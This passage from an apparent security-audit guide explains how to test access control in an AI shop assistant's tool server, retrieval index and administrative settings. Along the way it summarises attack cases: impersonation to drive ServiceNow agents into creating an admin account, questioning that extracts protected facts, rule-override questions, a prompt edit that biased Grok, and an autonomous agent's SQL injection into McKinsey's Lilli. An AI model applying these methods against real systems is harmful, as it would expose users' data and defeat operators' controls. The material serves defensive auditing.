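Duarte, Yang, Liu and their colleagues all tested their methods on web application backends and report no results for tool servers. An auditor therefore can't assume that ABSENTIA would find 19 of 30 flaws in the shop's tools or that FLINT would flag 85% of them.

Some of the methods should carry over, because a tool is a function that accepts a request and often looks up a record by its number. But Huang and colleagues, who analyzed 6,137 tool servers, describe features that make this code harder to review. Servers often choose the function that handles a tool call at run time. Developers may put checks in that function, in the code that selects it or in a separate helper. If a server reuses stored approvals, finding authorization code doesn't show that the server checks the current caller.

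FLINT assumes that the application has already identified the caller correctly. The auditor has to confirm this first on the shop's tool server. If the server receives only a shared key, or Ana's customer number as an argument from the model, the ownership checks in the 8 record tools cannot compare a record's owner with the authenticated caller.

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang and colleagues studied how tools use files. Their program infers which files each tool should be able to reach, screens the source code for tools that might reach other files, and then runs those tools with dummy credentials to see what they return. The researchers distinguish this from checking whether a tool's code matches its description. The shop's order tool could match its description by showing an order, but show it to the wrong customer.

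A scanner may also find nothing because it couldn't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for dangerous abilities, such as running commands, rather than missing access checks. On nine deliberately vulnerable tool servers, it detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't parse JavaScript properly. The researchers detected all seven by running the servers and monitoring their behaviour.

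## Testing tool calls with different callers

The result of a customer's refund request depends on the configuration, the gateway in front of the tool server and the credentials the application sends, as well as the code of the shop's refund tool. An auditor can test all of these together by making the same request as different callers and comparing the results with the access matrix. Tool calls account for 80 of the matrix's 112 cells: 64 for the 8 tools that take a record identifier and 16 for the 4 that don't.

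### One request, several callers

OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* describes the basic procedure. The tester logs in as two users with the same privileges, makes a request as one, and repeats it with the other's login session. If the second user receives the first user's private data or changes the first user's records, an access check is missing or wrong. The tester then repeats the request as users with other roles and without logging in.

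AuthMatrix, an add-on for Burp Suite, automates the comparison. Burp Suite is a program that records and resends web requests. The tester fills in a table of users, roles and requests and marks who should succeed with each request. AuthMatrix then sends each request as each user and highlights results that differ from the table. It decides whether a request succeeded by searching the response for text that the tester chose, so a poor choice of text can make a refusal look like a success.

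Suppose the shop's auditor sets up test accounts for a staff member, an administrator and two customers, Ana and Ben. The table shows invented results for refund requests sent directly to the tool server.

| Caller | Order | Expected result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Ana's, goods back | Refuse | Refused |
| Ana | Ana's, goods back | Allow | Refund issued |
| Ana | Ana's, goods not back | Refuse | Refused |
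| Ana | Ben's, goods back | Refuse | **Refund issued** |
| Staff member | Ben's, goods back | Allow | Refund issued |
| Staff member | Ben's, goods not back | Refuse | Refused |
| Staff member | The staff member's own, goods back | Refuse until the shop decides | **Refund issued** |
| Administrator | Ben's, goods back | Refuse until the shop decides | Refused |

The tool requires a login and waits for the returned goods, but it lets Ana refund Ben's order. The staff member's refund of their own order points to a missing rule instead, because the shop never decided whether staff may do this.

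Ben's order must match Ana's in everything except its owner. If Ben still had the goods, the tool would refuse Ana's request because of the returns rule, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the tool checks ownership.

Requests that should succeed are as necessary to the test as those that should be refused. A tool would match every "refuse" in the table if it refused everybody, or if it rejected the auditor's requests because of a typing error. The auditor should first get an allowed request to work, then change only the caller or the order. Each row needs a fresh order because the shop can refund an order only once.

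After each request, the auditor should look at the payment records as well as the reply. Nine of the flaws Yang and colleagues found were in code that kept running after a failed check, so an error message doesn't prove that no money moved.

The type of refusal can also show why a call failed. Under the Model Context Protocol's current authorization rules, a server returns status code 401 if the token is missing or invalid and 403 if the caller lacks permission. If Ana's request for Ben's refund returns 401, the test login has probably failed, and the auditor still doesn't know whether the tool checks who owns the refund. Some tools report a refusal inside a response with a success status code, so a script that reads only the code will count the refusal as a successful call.

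### Through the chat and directly

A customer's request normally reaches the refund tool through the model, which may refuse to call it. Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* describes a developer's test of this on an invented shop. The developer gave three models tools for looking up and cancelling orders, then asked each to use them on a stranger's order. When the tools had no ownership check, Claude Sonnet 5 refused every cancellation but completed every lookup (100 out of 100, according to the title of the developer's write-up). Once the developer added an ownership check, none of the three models revealed a stranger's order, and customers could still see their own.

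Neither tool had an access check, but an auditor who tried only cancellations, and only through the chat, would have concluded that this shop protected other people's orders.

Pixelworx, which sells software development, also concludes that better training didn't narrow the gap, because a smaller model leaked orders less consistently than a more heavily trained one. Three models are too few to show that, and the smaller model may have been worse at using the lookup tool.

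Yang and colleagues' results are one reason to examine reads as carefully as writes. Another is that a read leaves no refund or cancellation for the auditor to find afterwards. To check whether Ana can see Ben's order, the auditor can put an unusual word in its delivery note and search everything Ana receives for that word, including the model's summaries.

Direct tests can also miss faults, so the auditor needs both kinds of test. The table shows how to interpret the results when Ana asks for something she shouldn't get.

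| Through the chat | Directly, with Ana's credential | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Refused | The tool has a check, but the chat test didn't reach it |
| The model declines | Carried out | The model's refusal hides a missing check |
| The tool server refuses | Refused | The check works both ways |
| Carried out | Refused | The application doesn't send Ana's credential |

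In the last case, the tool server checks ownership correctly when the request identifies Ana as the caller. But the application may call the server with its own key, which gives access to every order. Testing the server directly with Ana's token would not reveal this, so the auditor has to capture a request from the application to the tool server and check which credential it carries.

If the tool server accepts only one shared key, nobody can call it as Ana, so any ownership check must be in the code in front of the server. The auditor should test that code and confirm that callers can't reach the server without going through it.

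Tests through the chat also need repeating, because a model may respond differently to the same request. An assistant that makes the improper call 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of declining 20 times in a row (0.86 to the 20th power). One that makes it 3% of the time has about the same chance of declining 100 times in a row. An ownership check in code usually needs only one test for each cell and route, unless its result depends on something that changes between calls, such as a stored approval.

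The auditor should record the tool calls during these tests, since an assistant's account of them can be wrong. The assistant may even decline the request after the tool has returned Ben's address.

### Every tool, before and after an approval

A server that rejects callers without a token may still let a customer's token call tools meant for staff, so the auditor has to call all 12 tools as each kind of caller. Even the login check can be missing on the endpoint that receives the calls, as it was in nginx-ui.

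Gateways are another possible gap, because they may check the tool name only in a request's header, not in the message itself. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that a mismatch between the two can get past security controls. The protocol has a specific error for mismatched headers, according to its list of changes. The auditor should confirm that the shop's server returns this error, particularly if only the gateway checks which tools a caller may use.

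Some faults appear only after somebody else has used the product. Huang and colleagues call one of them caller identity confusion, in which a server reuses one person's approval for the next caller. Testing for it takes four steps, here with the outside company that pays the shop's refunds:

1. Before anyone has approved the connection to the refund company, Ana requests a refund on Ben's order. The server should refuse.
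2. The staff member approves the connection and issues a refund on a different order.
3. Ana repeats her request. The server should still refuse.
4. The staff member withdraws the approval and requests another refund. The server should refuse this too.

If the server refuses in step 1 and pays in step 3, it has used the staff member's approval for Ana. An auditor who tested only a freshly started server would see the first refusal and miss the fault. Step 4 is included because some servers load a credential at startup and keep it. Dhamsania warns that nobody can meaningfully revoke a token held in a running program's memory, and advises developers to fetch credentials at each call.

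### Test accounts and permission

The auditor needs written permission from the shop's owner, which should name the systems and the dates. The shop can't give permission to test the refund company's servers, so the auditor should use the refund company's test mode or ask that company for permission.

Every account and record used in these tests should be created for the test. If Ana's account can open any order, the auditor can show the flaw with Ben's test order and has no reason to look at a real customer's. If real data appears anyway, the auditor should stop, keep as little of it as possible and tell the shop.

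Refunds, cancellations and address changes are safest to test on a separate copy of the product, because some of their effects are hard to undo. The shop can reverse a test refund, but it can't recall an emailed instruction to the warehouse to destroy a parcel. But the copy may be configured differently from the live product, and some of the faults in LiteLLM installations came from how operators had set them up. The auditor should therefore compare the two configurations and repeat the reads on the live product, using the test orders.

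### What MCP has required since 2024

Every version of MCP has allowed tool servers that don't check callers' identities, so a supplier's statement that its server complies with the protocol doesn't show the auditor that the server checks who is calling.

When the Model Context Protocol came out in November 2024, its *Overview* (2024) stated that authentication and authorization were not part of the core specification. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The March 2025 version introduced rules based on OAuth, and three revisions have changed them since.

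| Version | Authorization | Main rules and changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Outside the core protocol | Clients and servers may choose their own methods |
| March 2025 | Optional | Servers that use the OAuth rules must validate tokens; no explicit rule that a token must be meant for that server |
| June 2025 | Optional | Clients must name the server they want a token for; servers must reject tokens meant for others and must not pass a client's token on |
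| November 2025 | Optional | Clients can ask for further permissions as they need them; a new way for clients to identify themselves becomes the recommended one |
| July 2026 | Optional | Clients must check which login service answered them, if the answer identifies it; automatic registration of clients is on its way out |

A public tool server with no login complies with the current version of the rules, because authorization is optional. A server that offers authorization over HTTP "should" follow the OAuth rules, which in technical standards means that its developers need a good reason to depart from them. A server that follows the OAuth rules "must" do certain things, such as validate every token.

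Published accounts often overlook that authorization is optional in the protocol. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory over HTTP from March 2025, and SC Media reported that the July 2026 version mandates it. Both are wrong, although a server that does have authorization should use OAuth.

The change in November 2025 lets a client start with few permissions. Ana's assistant might hold a token that can only read orders. If the assistant calls the refund tool, the server should return a 403 error and name the permission the call needs. The client can then ask Ana for that permission. An auditor can test this by calling the refund tool with the read-only token and checking that the server itself refuses the call, whatever the assistant does next.

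The July 2026 rule about login services applies to clients that use several of them. Suppose the shop's application gets tokens for its own tool server from one service and tokens for a delivery company's server from another. If the delivery company's login service were malicious, it might trick the application into handing over a login code that the shop's service had issued. The application now has to record which service it expects a reply from and compare that with the name in the reply. So far, login services "should" include their names but don't have to, though a later version of Model Context Protocol is expected to require it.

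Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in the July release and notes that OAuth users have known the underlying ideas for years. The changes cover tasks such as finding the right login service, keeping credentials separate and renewing tokens. None requires a server to compare an order's owner with the caller. The closest rule, in the protocol's security considerations, requires servers to take all necessary steps to ensure that unauthorized parties receive no data. This rule covers Ben's order but doesn't specify how the shop should protect it.

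*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced that the successor to the July 2026 version is due on 30 March 2027, with a release every six months after that. An audit report should name the version it used. The maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before each release, so an auditor working in early 2027 can read the new rules before they take effect.

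### A token for one server

An access token works for whoever holds it. Suppose the shop and the delivery company both trust the same login service, and Ana has a token for the delivery company's tool server. If the shop's server checks only that a token is genuine and unexpired, it will accept Ana's token. A dishonest employee at the delivery company, or someone who broke into its server, could then use the token to read her orders at the shop.

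The remedy is to write the intended server into the token as its audience. The client names the server when it asks for a token, and the login service puts that name in the token. The server must then reject any token that names a different server, because the first two steps have no effect without this check.

The second step can fail without an error. Clients must name the server even if the login service doesn't support the feature, and such a service may issue a token with no audience. A recording of the client's request is therefore poor evidence that the token is restricted. The auditor should inspect the token, then send the shop's tool server a valid test token issued for another of the shop's servers. The tool server should answer 401. The auditor also needs to show that the same token works on the server it was issued for, because an expired token would also get a 401.

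Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls confusion over a token's audience the most common exploit in production, but the article has no figures to support this. The mistake is worth testing for because it is easy to make. A server that doesn't check the audience still works normally for every honest user.

The rule against forwarding tokens protects the tool server's calls to other services. If the shop's tool server forwarded Ana's token to the refund company, that company would hold a credential that works at the shop. Even if the tool server uses a separate credential for the refund company, it must still check whether Ana is allowed the refund, because the refund company may know only that the request came from the shop.

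### Evidence for each hop

To learn which identity reached each system, the auditor should ask for the records of one allowed request and one refused request from the tests, because a diagram of the login process shows only what the developers intended.

| Hop | Evidence | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the application | Login record | Ana's account, and how she proved it was hers |
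| Application to tool server | Contents of the test token | Ana as the user, this server as the audience, a short lifetime |
| Decision in the tool server | Log entries for both requests | Caller, tool, order number and decision |
| Tool server to database or refund company | The receiving system's log | A credential other than the token Ana's client sent |
| Approval of an outside connection | Record of the approval | Who gave it, for which permissions and until when |

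The auditor should ask for the readable contents of a test token rather than a working token. Model Context Protocol warns that anyone who finds a token in a server's logs can make requests that look legitimate. If the token is a random string with no readable contents, the shop should show how its server looks up the user and the audience.

The first row is entirely the shop's responsibility. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) description of one of its interest groups treats how an application authenticates its own users as the application's concern, not the protocol's. A tool server can follow every MCP rule and still act for the wrong person if the application confuses Ana with Ben.

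The last row may look different in a large company. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced an MCP extension that lets an organization decide centrally which tool servers its staff can use. Employees log in once, without a separate approval screen for each server. In that case, an auditor should ask for the central policy and test a tool call from an employee it excludes.

Even a complete record of approval can't prove that the staff member wanted this particular refund, only that they let the assistant issue refunds. Dissanayaka points out that a user consents once under OAuth, but an agent may then make hundreds of calls that the user never pictured.

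### The ServiceNow flaw

Large organizations use ServiceNow's software to run IT support and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone without an account could give instructions to AI agents while impersonating any ServiceNow user. This required only the user's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

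ServiceNow lets its chatbot answer people on outside services such as Slack. The outside service proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then links each person who writes in to a ServiceNow account. When the company extended this to AI agents, it made the mistakes of shipping the same unchanging secret to all its customers and linking people to accounts by email address alone. Nobody had to log in or pass a second check, so ServiceNow's usual login protections never applied.

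According to AppOmni, impersonation would have done relatively little harm without the agents. One agent that came with the product could create records of almost any kind, and Costello used it in a demonstration to create an administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but it asked in the same conversation that the impersonator controlled. If the shop's assistant asks "Are you sure?" before a refund, that may prevent accidents, but it doesn't check whether the caller is authorized to request the refund.

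ServiceNow had another interface to its agents that required an account, so, as with nginx-ui, one interface had a check that the other lacked. Customers might not have known that the agents were reachable, because an active agent could run even if nobody had made it available in a chat channel.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, by replacing the shared secrets and removing the powerful agent. The Hacker News reported that ServiceNow applied the update to most of the installations it hosts and also gave it to customers who run the software themselves. AppOmni says hosted customers don't need to do anything, but MITRE's record lists separate updates for hosted customers with unusual configurations, so an auditor should confirm the installed version.

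The Hacker News found no evidence of attacks when the flaw became public in January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 January. AppOmni has published a working demonstration, which makes any installation without the update easier to attack.

The tests in the refund table would not have caught this flaw, because the visitor doesn't claim to be anybody and everyone else logs in to their own test account. The auditor also needs to test a caller who hasn't logged in but claims to be Ana. If the shop lets customers reach the assistant by email or a messaging app, the auditor should test whether knowing Ana's address is enough to see her orders there.

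AppOmni recommends a second login check whenever a product links an outside identity to an account. It warns that changing ServiceNow's setting for this isn't enough, because the script that does the linking must also perform the check. It also advises customers to review new agents before use and switch off any that nobody needs. ServiceNow's update can't fix the same mistake in a connection that a customer built.

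## Testing data retrieval

The shop's tool server can look up an order's owner before it pays a refund, because the request names the order. It can't check ownership before a search, because a search doesn't name a record. If Ana asks why parcels arrive late, the software picks the help articles and archived support conversations that most resemble her question. These can include other customers' conversations, even though the access matrix allows her to see only her own.

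### How a document reaches the model

Most products search a copy of their documents, called an index. For the shop's archive, the process has six steps:

1. The indexing software copies each conversation and splits it into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. It records who may read each passage, for instance by storing the customer's account number with it.
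4. When Ana asks a question, the search converts it into a vector and finds the passages with the closest vectors.
5. A filter compares Ana's identity with the recorded permissions and removes the passages she may not read.
6. The application places the remaining passages in the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

The search ranks passages by relevance, regardless of who owns them. A product therefore has to add the rule stated in *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026): a passage d may enter the input for user u and question q only if relevance(q, d) > θ and the policy permits u to read d, where θ is the product's relevance threshold.

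The filter depends on what step 3 recorded. Microsoft warns developers using Azure AI Search that splitting a document can separate the text from its sensitivity label. The service doesn't filter the resulting passages unless developers copy the label to each one. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing labels on a test system that let unlabelled documents through. (They are a different team from the one that tested repairs.) When 12.5% of documents lacked labels, the model copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Denying access to unlabelled documents would have followed Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

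The filter also depends on getting the right identity. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, explains in *Document-level access controls* that its document search filters by whatever email address the application supplies and can't confirm that the address belongs to the person asking. AWS therefore calls the feature "not a security boundary". If the shop let the model fill in that address, Ana could get Ben's conversations even if the filter worked correctly.

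### Filtering before the search, after it, or at the source

| Where the product checks permissions | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the index, before or during the search | Extra storage, or a database that can apply permissions as it searches | The index holds outdated or missing permissions |
| After the search | Missing results in large collections | One route skips the filter, or other software reads the results first |
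| In the source system, when the user asks | Extra requests and reliance on the source | The source rejects the requests, and results disappear without an error |

OpenFGA, an open-source authorization project, describes filtering after the search as the most common approach. It works well in small collections. Suppose instead that the shop's archive has 50,000 passages, 10 of them Ana's, and the search returns the closest 20. If Ana's passages are no closer to her question than anyone else's, a search returns an average of 20 × 10/50,000 = 0.004 of them. The filter then removes everyone else's passages, which almost always leaves Ana with no results.

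Arceo and Narsing measured this loss. Their search found everything it should have in its top five results when there were 100 passages, but only 0.2% when there were 50,000. No unauthorized passage got through, so a test that checked only for leaks would have passed even though the search missed almost everything it should have found.

A filter in application code can also have bugs. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated such bugs and found leaks in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, compared with none when the database itself applied the permissions. The rate depends on the bugs they chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate for real products. A test can easily miss a fault this rare. With a 0.2% leak rate, an auditor who asked 300 independent questions would see no leak about 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰).

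Liu and colleagues cite a much worse result, in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with the same order of steps. The results probably differ because the 86.1% counts passages the search returned before the filter removed them. This matters if a second model re-ranks the results or a log stores them before they are filtered, because the unauthorized text has then reached a component that may not protect it.

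Filtering earlier avoids this problem. One way is to build a separate index for each role, but a document that several roles may read must then be copied into each role's index. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which this took 27 times the storage of a single index. The paper's compromise, which groups documents and duplicates only some of them, answered queries up to six times faster than a shared index filtered after the search and used 1.4 times as much storage as that index. The shop's archive is an easier case because each conversation belongs to one customer. Separate indexes for customers would duplicate nothing, and adding one for staff would only double the storage.

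The third option is to check permissions in the source system. Microsoft offers a way to remotely query SharePoint, its document-storage product, which then applies its own current permissions. AWS combines two approaches: it first filters documents using the permissions it last copied from SharePoint, then checks in SharePoint whether the user still has access to each remaining document. If the necessary certificate has expired, AWS withholds every document and reports no error. That is the safe way to fail, but an auditor who sees no results for Ben's conversation might wrongly conclude that the filter worked.

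Some products use a model to infer who should see which data. Liu and colleagues report that one such filter had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter caught only 74.35% of confidential requests when users didn't name the project they were asking about. When the shop already knows which account a conversation belongs to, comparing account numbers takes less computation and is more reliable.

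### Permissions that change after indexing

A staff member who leaves the support team should lose access to the archive. If the filter uses permissions stored in the index, that person keeps access until the stored permissions are updated. In Azure AI Search, a change to a SharePoint document's own permissions takes effect after the next successful indexing run. A change that the document inherits from its folder or site requires a separate refresh, so an administrator could restrict access to a whole folder and leave its contents searchable.

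Published delays for permission changes vary, and some of the documentation is out of date. Microsoft's guide to the connectors that bring outside data into its Copilot assistant says that changes may take up to 24 hours and apply only after the source is fully re-read. But Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), a roadmap entry updated in October 2026, lists more frequent permission updates as generally available since July. AWS gives a typical delay of about two minutes, even with its live check.

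Some databases take a short time to stop returning an item after it is marked as hidden. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on removing suspect documents from an index, tested searches run immediately after an item was marked. In one small database, the search still returned hidden items in about 29% to 48% of attempts. Filtering the results after the search removed all the hidden items, which is a good reason to keep such a filter even if the database also filters.

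*AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of authority in AI agents, includes a suitable test, which removes a user's access to a document and then verifies that a new query can't retrieve it and that other users' permissions haven't changed. The shop's auditor should first confirm that the staff member can retrieve a test conversation. After removing the access, the auditor repeats the query every few minutes and records when it stops retrieving the conversation. The auditor needs to run the test once for a change to a single document and once for a change to its folder or group. The shop has to decide how long a delay is acceptable, preferably before it sees the results.

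The index may also limit how many permissions it can hold. Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce entries beyond that limit. Testers won't find this problem by using a document shared with three people.

### Copies in caches, summaries and memory

Removing a passage from the search results doesn't remove text that the product has already copied elsewhere. Arceo and Narsing describe how retrieved text builds up in the model's input during a long conversation without anyone rechecking permissions. If a staff member loses access mid-conversation, the assistant can still answer from passages it retrieved earlier. The staff member has already had the chance to read those passages, so the risk is more serious when a copy reaches somebody who hasn't.

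Summaries are one such copy. Suppose the assistant summarizes all customers' complaints each week and saves the summary as a public help article. The filter will correctly let Ana read it, even if it includes Ben's address. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that after an improper access, an organization must be able to identify every result derived from it. The shop would therefore need to record which conversations went into each summary. The auditor can pick a summary and ask for that list.

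Many assistants also store facts from past conversations and use them in later ones. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes that an assistant use a stored fact only if everyone now present was in its original audience. If Ana told the assistant something in private, it couldn't use that in a chat that included Ben. If they were both present when she said it, the assistant could use it later with Ben alone. This rule is easy to test with two accounts, but it would be too strict for support staff, who need to read what a customer wrote before they joined.

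Stored facts also go out of date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether five memory systems stop returning records they have marked as invalid. In its example, the harmful record is a policy that the organization wrote and later withdrew, so checking where the record came from wouldn't help. The software has to check whether the record is still valid each time it reads it.

Deletion may also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues describe research in which vectors marked as deleted remained in a database's index. Until the index was rebuilt, an attacker with access to it could partly reconstruct the text. Asking the assistant questions wouldn't expose this, so the auditor should ask how and when the shop rebuilds its index after a deletion.

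### The Copilot fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a person's email and their organization's files. An organization can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using the contents. A labelled item may still appear in an answer's citations by design, so seeing its title there doesn't show that the policy has failed.

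In early 2026 the policy failed for two mail folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes advisory CW1226324, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts. Labelled emails in other folders didn't appear to be affected.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers report the fault |
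| 3 February | Microsoft issues the advisory, finds the code error and starts deploying a fix |
| About two weeks later | The news site BleepingComputer reports the fault publicly |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft says some users have confirmed that the fix works, and continues to monitor the rest |

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* traces most of these dates to Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft started deploying the fix within three hours of logging the fault, but 16 days later the fix still hadn't reached every customer. An auditor should therefore retest in the customer's own installation rather than rely on the date of the fix. The Stack couldn't establish whether 21 January was when the fault began or only when users first reported it. TechInformed found that public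 copies of Microsoft's incident notices didn't include the number of organizations or emails affected.

Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see." Copilot had shown users emails from their own mailboxes that they had written themselves. England's National Health Service, which had posted the notice for its staff, said that the contents of the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed, according to a BBC News report reprinted by Ada Derana.

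Critics objected that the organizations had configured Copilot not to process these emails at all. Harry Mylonas, who works on governance for cloud systems, told The Stack that many executives believe a label satisfies their duty of care, and that the fault showed that they were wrong. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent emails presumably contained whole threads, including messages from other people. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left an organization or crossed boundaries within one.

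Nothing in these accounts contradicts Microsoft's claim that users saw only their own mail. Even messages quoted in a sent thread were already in the sender's mailbox. But Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its own advisory. The policies still existed, but Copilot didn't follow them in two folders. The rule that failed governed what the assistant could read on a user's behalf, and the customer was entitled to have it enforced whether or not another person saw the mail.

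An auditor who had tested the policy only with a labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work. To catch the fault, the test needed a labelled email in every folder. The test should also cover every place where people use Copilot. A Microsoft notice about restriction messages lists five, including Teams, Outlook on the web and the Edge browser, so four mail folders would require 5 × 4 = 20 tests for each label. If the shop's archive holds chats, emails and notes of phone calls, the auditor needs a test record of each kind.

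### Asking for marked documents

Arceo and Narsing published a test that an auditor can adapt. They created 300 documents on partly overlapping subjects, 100 each for invented finance, engineering and legal departments. They then asked 300 questions as users entitled to the answers and 300 as users from the wrong department, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. For each question in the second set, they recorded whether the search returned any unauthorized passages.

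Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of the questions from the wrong department retrieved something unauthorized. With the filter, none did. The filter also stopped another 90 questions written to get the system to ignore its rules, because it doesn't depend on how a question is worded. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. Arceo and Narsing were testing their own design, with the correct owner recorded for every document. Their results show that the filter works when the ownership records are correct, so an audit also has to check those records.

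For the shop, the auditor can write test conversations for Ana and Ben, each containing an invented fact. In his, Ben might say that the courier left his parcel with a florist whose name appears nowhere else. Ana then asks where couriers leave late parcels. The auditor records both the model's answer and the passages that reached its input. The table shows invented results.

| Caller | Source | Marked document | Expected | Retrieved | In the answer |
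|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Help articles | Published article | Allow | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Help articles | Unpublished draft | Refuse | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Visitor | Archive | Ana's conversation | Refuse | No | No |
| Ana | Archive | Ana's conversation | Allow | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Archive | Ben's conversation | Refuse | **Yes** | No |
| Staff member | Archive | Ben's conversation | Allow | Yes | Yes |
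| Administrator | Archive | Ben's conversation | Refuse until the shop decides | No | No |

When Ana asked about late parcels, the model received Ben's conversation but happened not to use it. An auditor who read only the answers would have passed the archive, even though the model might quote Ben next time. The staff member's result shows that Ben's conversation is in the index and that the question is close enough to find it. A "No" for another user therefore means more than a failed search. These comparisons should use an index as large as the live one, because a filter applied after the search may lose Ana's own conversation only when the index holds thousands of others.

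A model can paraphrase, so searching its answers for the exact marked wording isn't enough. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped all long verbatim copying, but a questioner who adapted to the replies still recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% within three. The auditor should therefore ask follow-up questions and check the answers for any mention of the florist as well as for Ben's sentences.

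Published research is little help in judging how often real products fail such a test. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems, and only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. In 51 of the 118, the attacker could ask only one question. In these studies, researchers also tested defences they had built themselves, and 92% of the studies reported an improvement.

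### Files that too many people can read

Ana also received an unpublished help article. Before reporting a failed check, the auditor should look up who was allowed to read the draft. If a shop employee saved it in a folder open to everyone, the filter correctly applied the recorded permission, but that permission was wrong, so rewriting the filter wouldn't help.

The same answer on Ana's screen can therefore have three causes, each with a different repair.

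| Permission in the source | Permission in the index | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Deny | The filter failed or didn't run | Fix the code |
| Deny | Allow | The index is out of date, or someone copied the permission wrongly | Fix the copying and refresh the index |
| Allow | Allow | The file was shared too widely | Change the permission in the source |

Microsoft warns administrators of its Copilot connectors about permission mistakes such as unintentionally granting access to "Everyone". Such mistakes often did no harm when people had to know where to look for a file. An assistant searches everything its user has permission to open, so it can return a salary list to someone who asked a general question about pay. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) called the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering", with the assistant able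 to search freely across SharePoint.

To find existing files that too many people can read, the auditor has to list every document open to all staff or to the public and ask its owner whether that was intended. Marked documents can't show how many such files there are, because the auditor chose their permissions. For the shop, the list should start with everything in the help-article folder that the shop never published.

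## Testing administrative functions

One of the six settings for the shop's assistant controls which folders it may search, and therefore what every customer can find. A missing role check on a setting lets one caller change the assistant for everybody, whereas a missing ownership check on the order tool exposes orders to callers who ask for them.

### What an AI product adds

An ordinary web application already has administrative functions for accounts and roles. A product built on a language model usually adds several more.

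| Function | What the wrong person could do with it |
|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Change the answers that every user gets |
| Register or change a tool | Send users' data somewhere new |
| Set approval rules | Let refunds go out without a person's approval |
| Manage keys | Call the model or the tool server as the application |
| Read conversation logs | See what every user has typed |
| Configure agents | Connect an agent to a different model, data source or account |

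One interface often controls most administrative functions. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes the administrative panel of a large organization's assistant. The researchers got in with leaked administrator credentials, so the panel's role check may have been sound. From the panel, they could read every conversation, open uploaded files, change the agents' configuration and alter permission groups. The panel also displayed users' working login tokens, one of which gave access to profile data in a directory of millions of employee accounts.

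A single edit to a prompt can change what a chatbot tells its users. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed the prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and said someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

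The two incidents need different fixes. In February the employee could apparently change the prompt alone, so xAI needed a stricter rule. In May it had a rule requiring review, but someone got around it. An auditor should ask who may edit the prompt and whether that person can skip the review.

### What CodeWall reported about Lilli

Lilli is an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023. More than 70% of McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees use it to search the firm's research and discuss client work. On 28 February 2026, the security firm CodeWall pointed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a login.

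CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that Lilli's API documentation was public and described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. (The 22 in the sampling calculation for 200 routes comes from this case.) One of the 22 had an SQL injection flaw. CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and write the entire production database.

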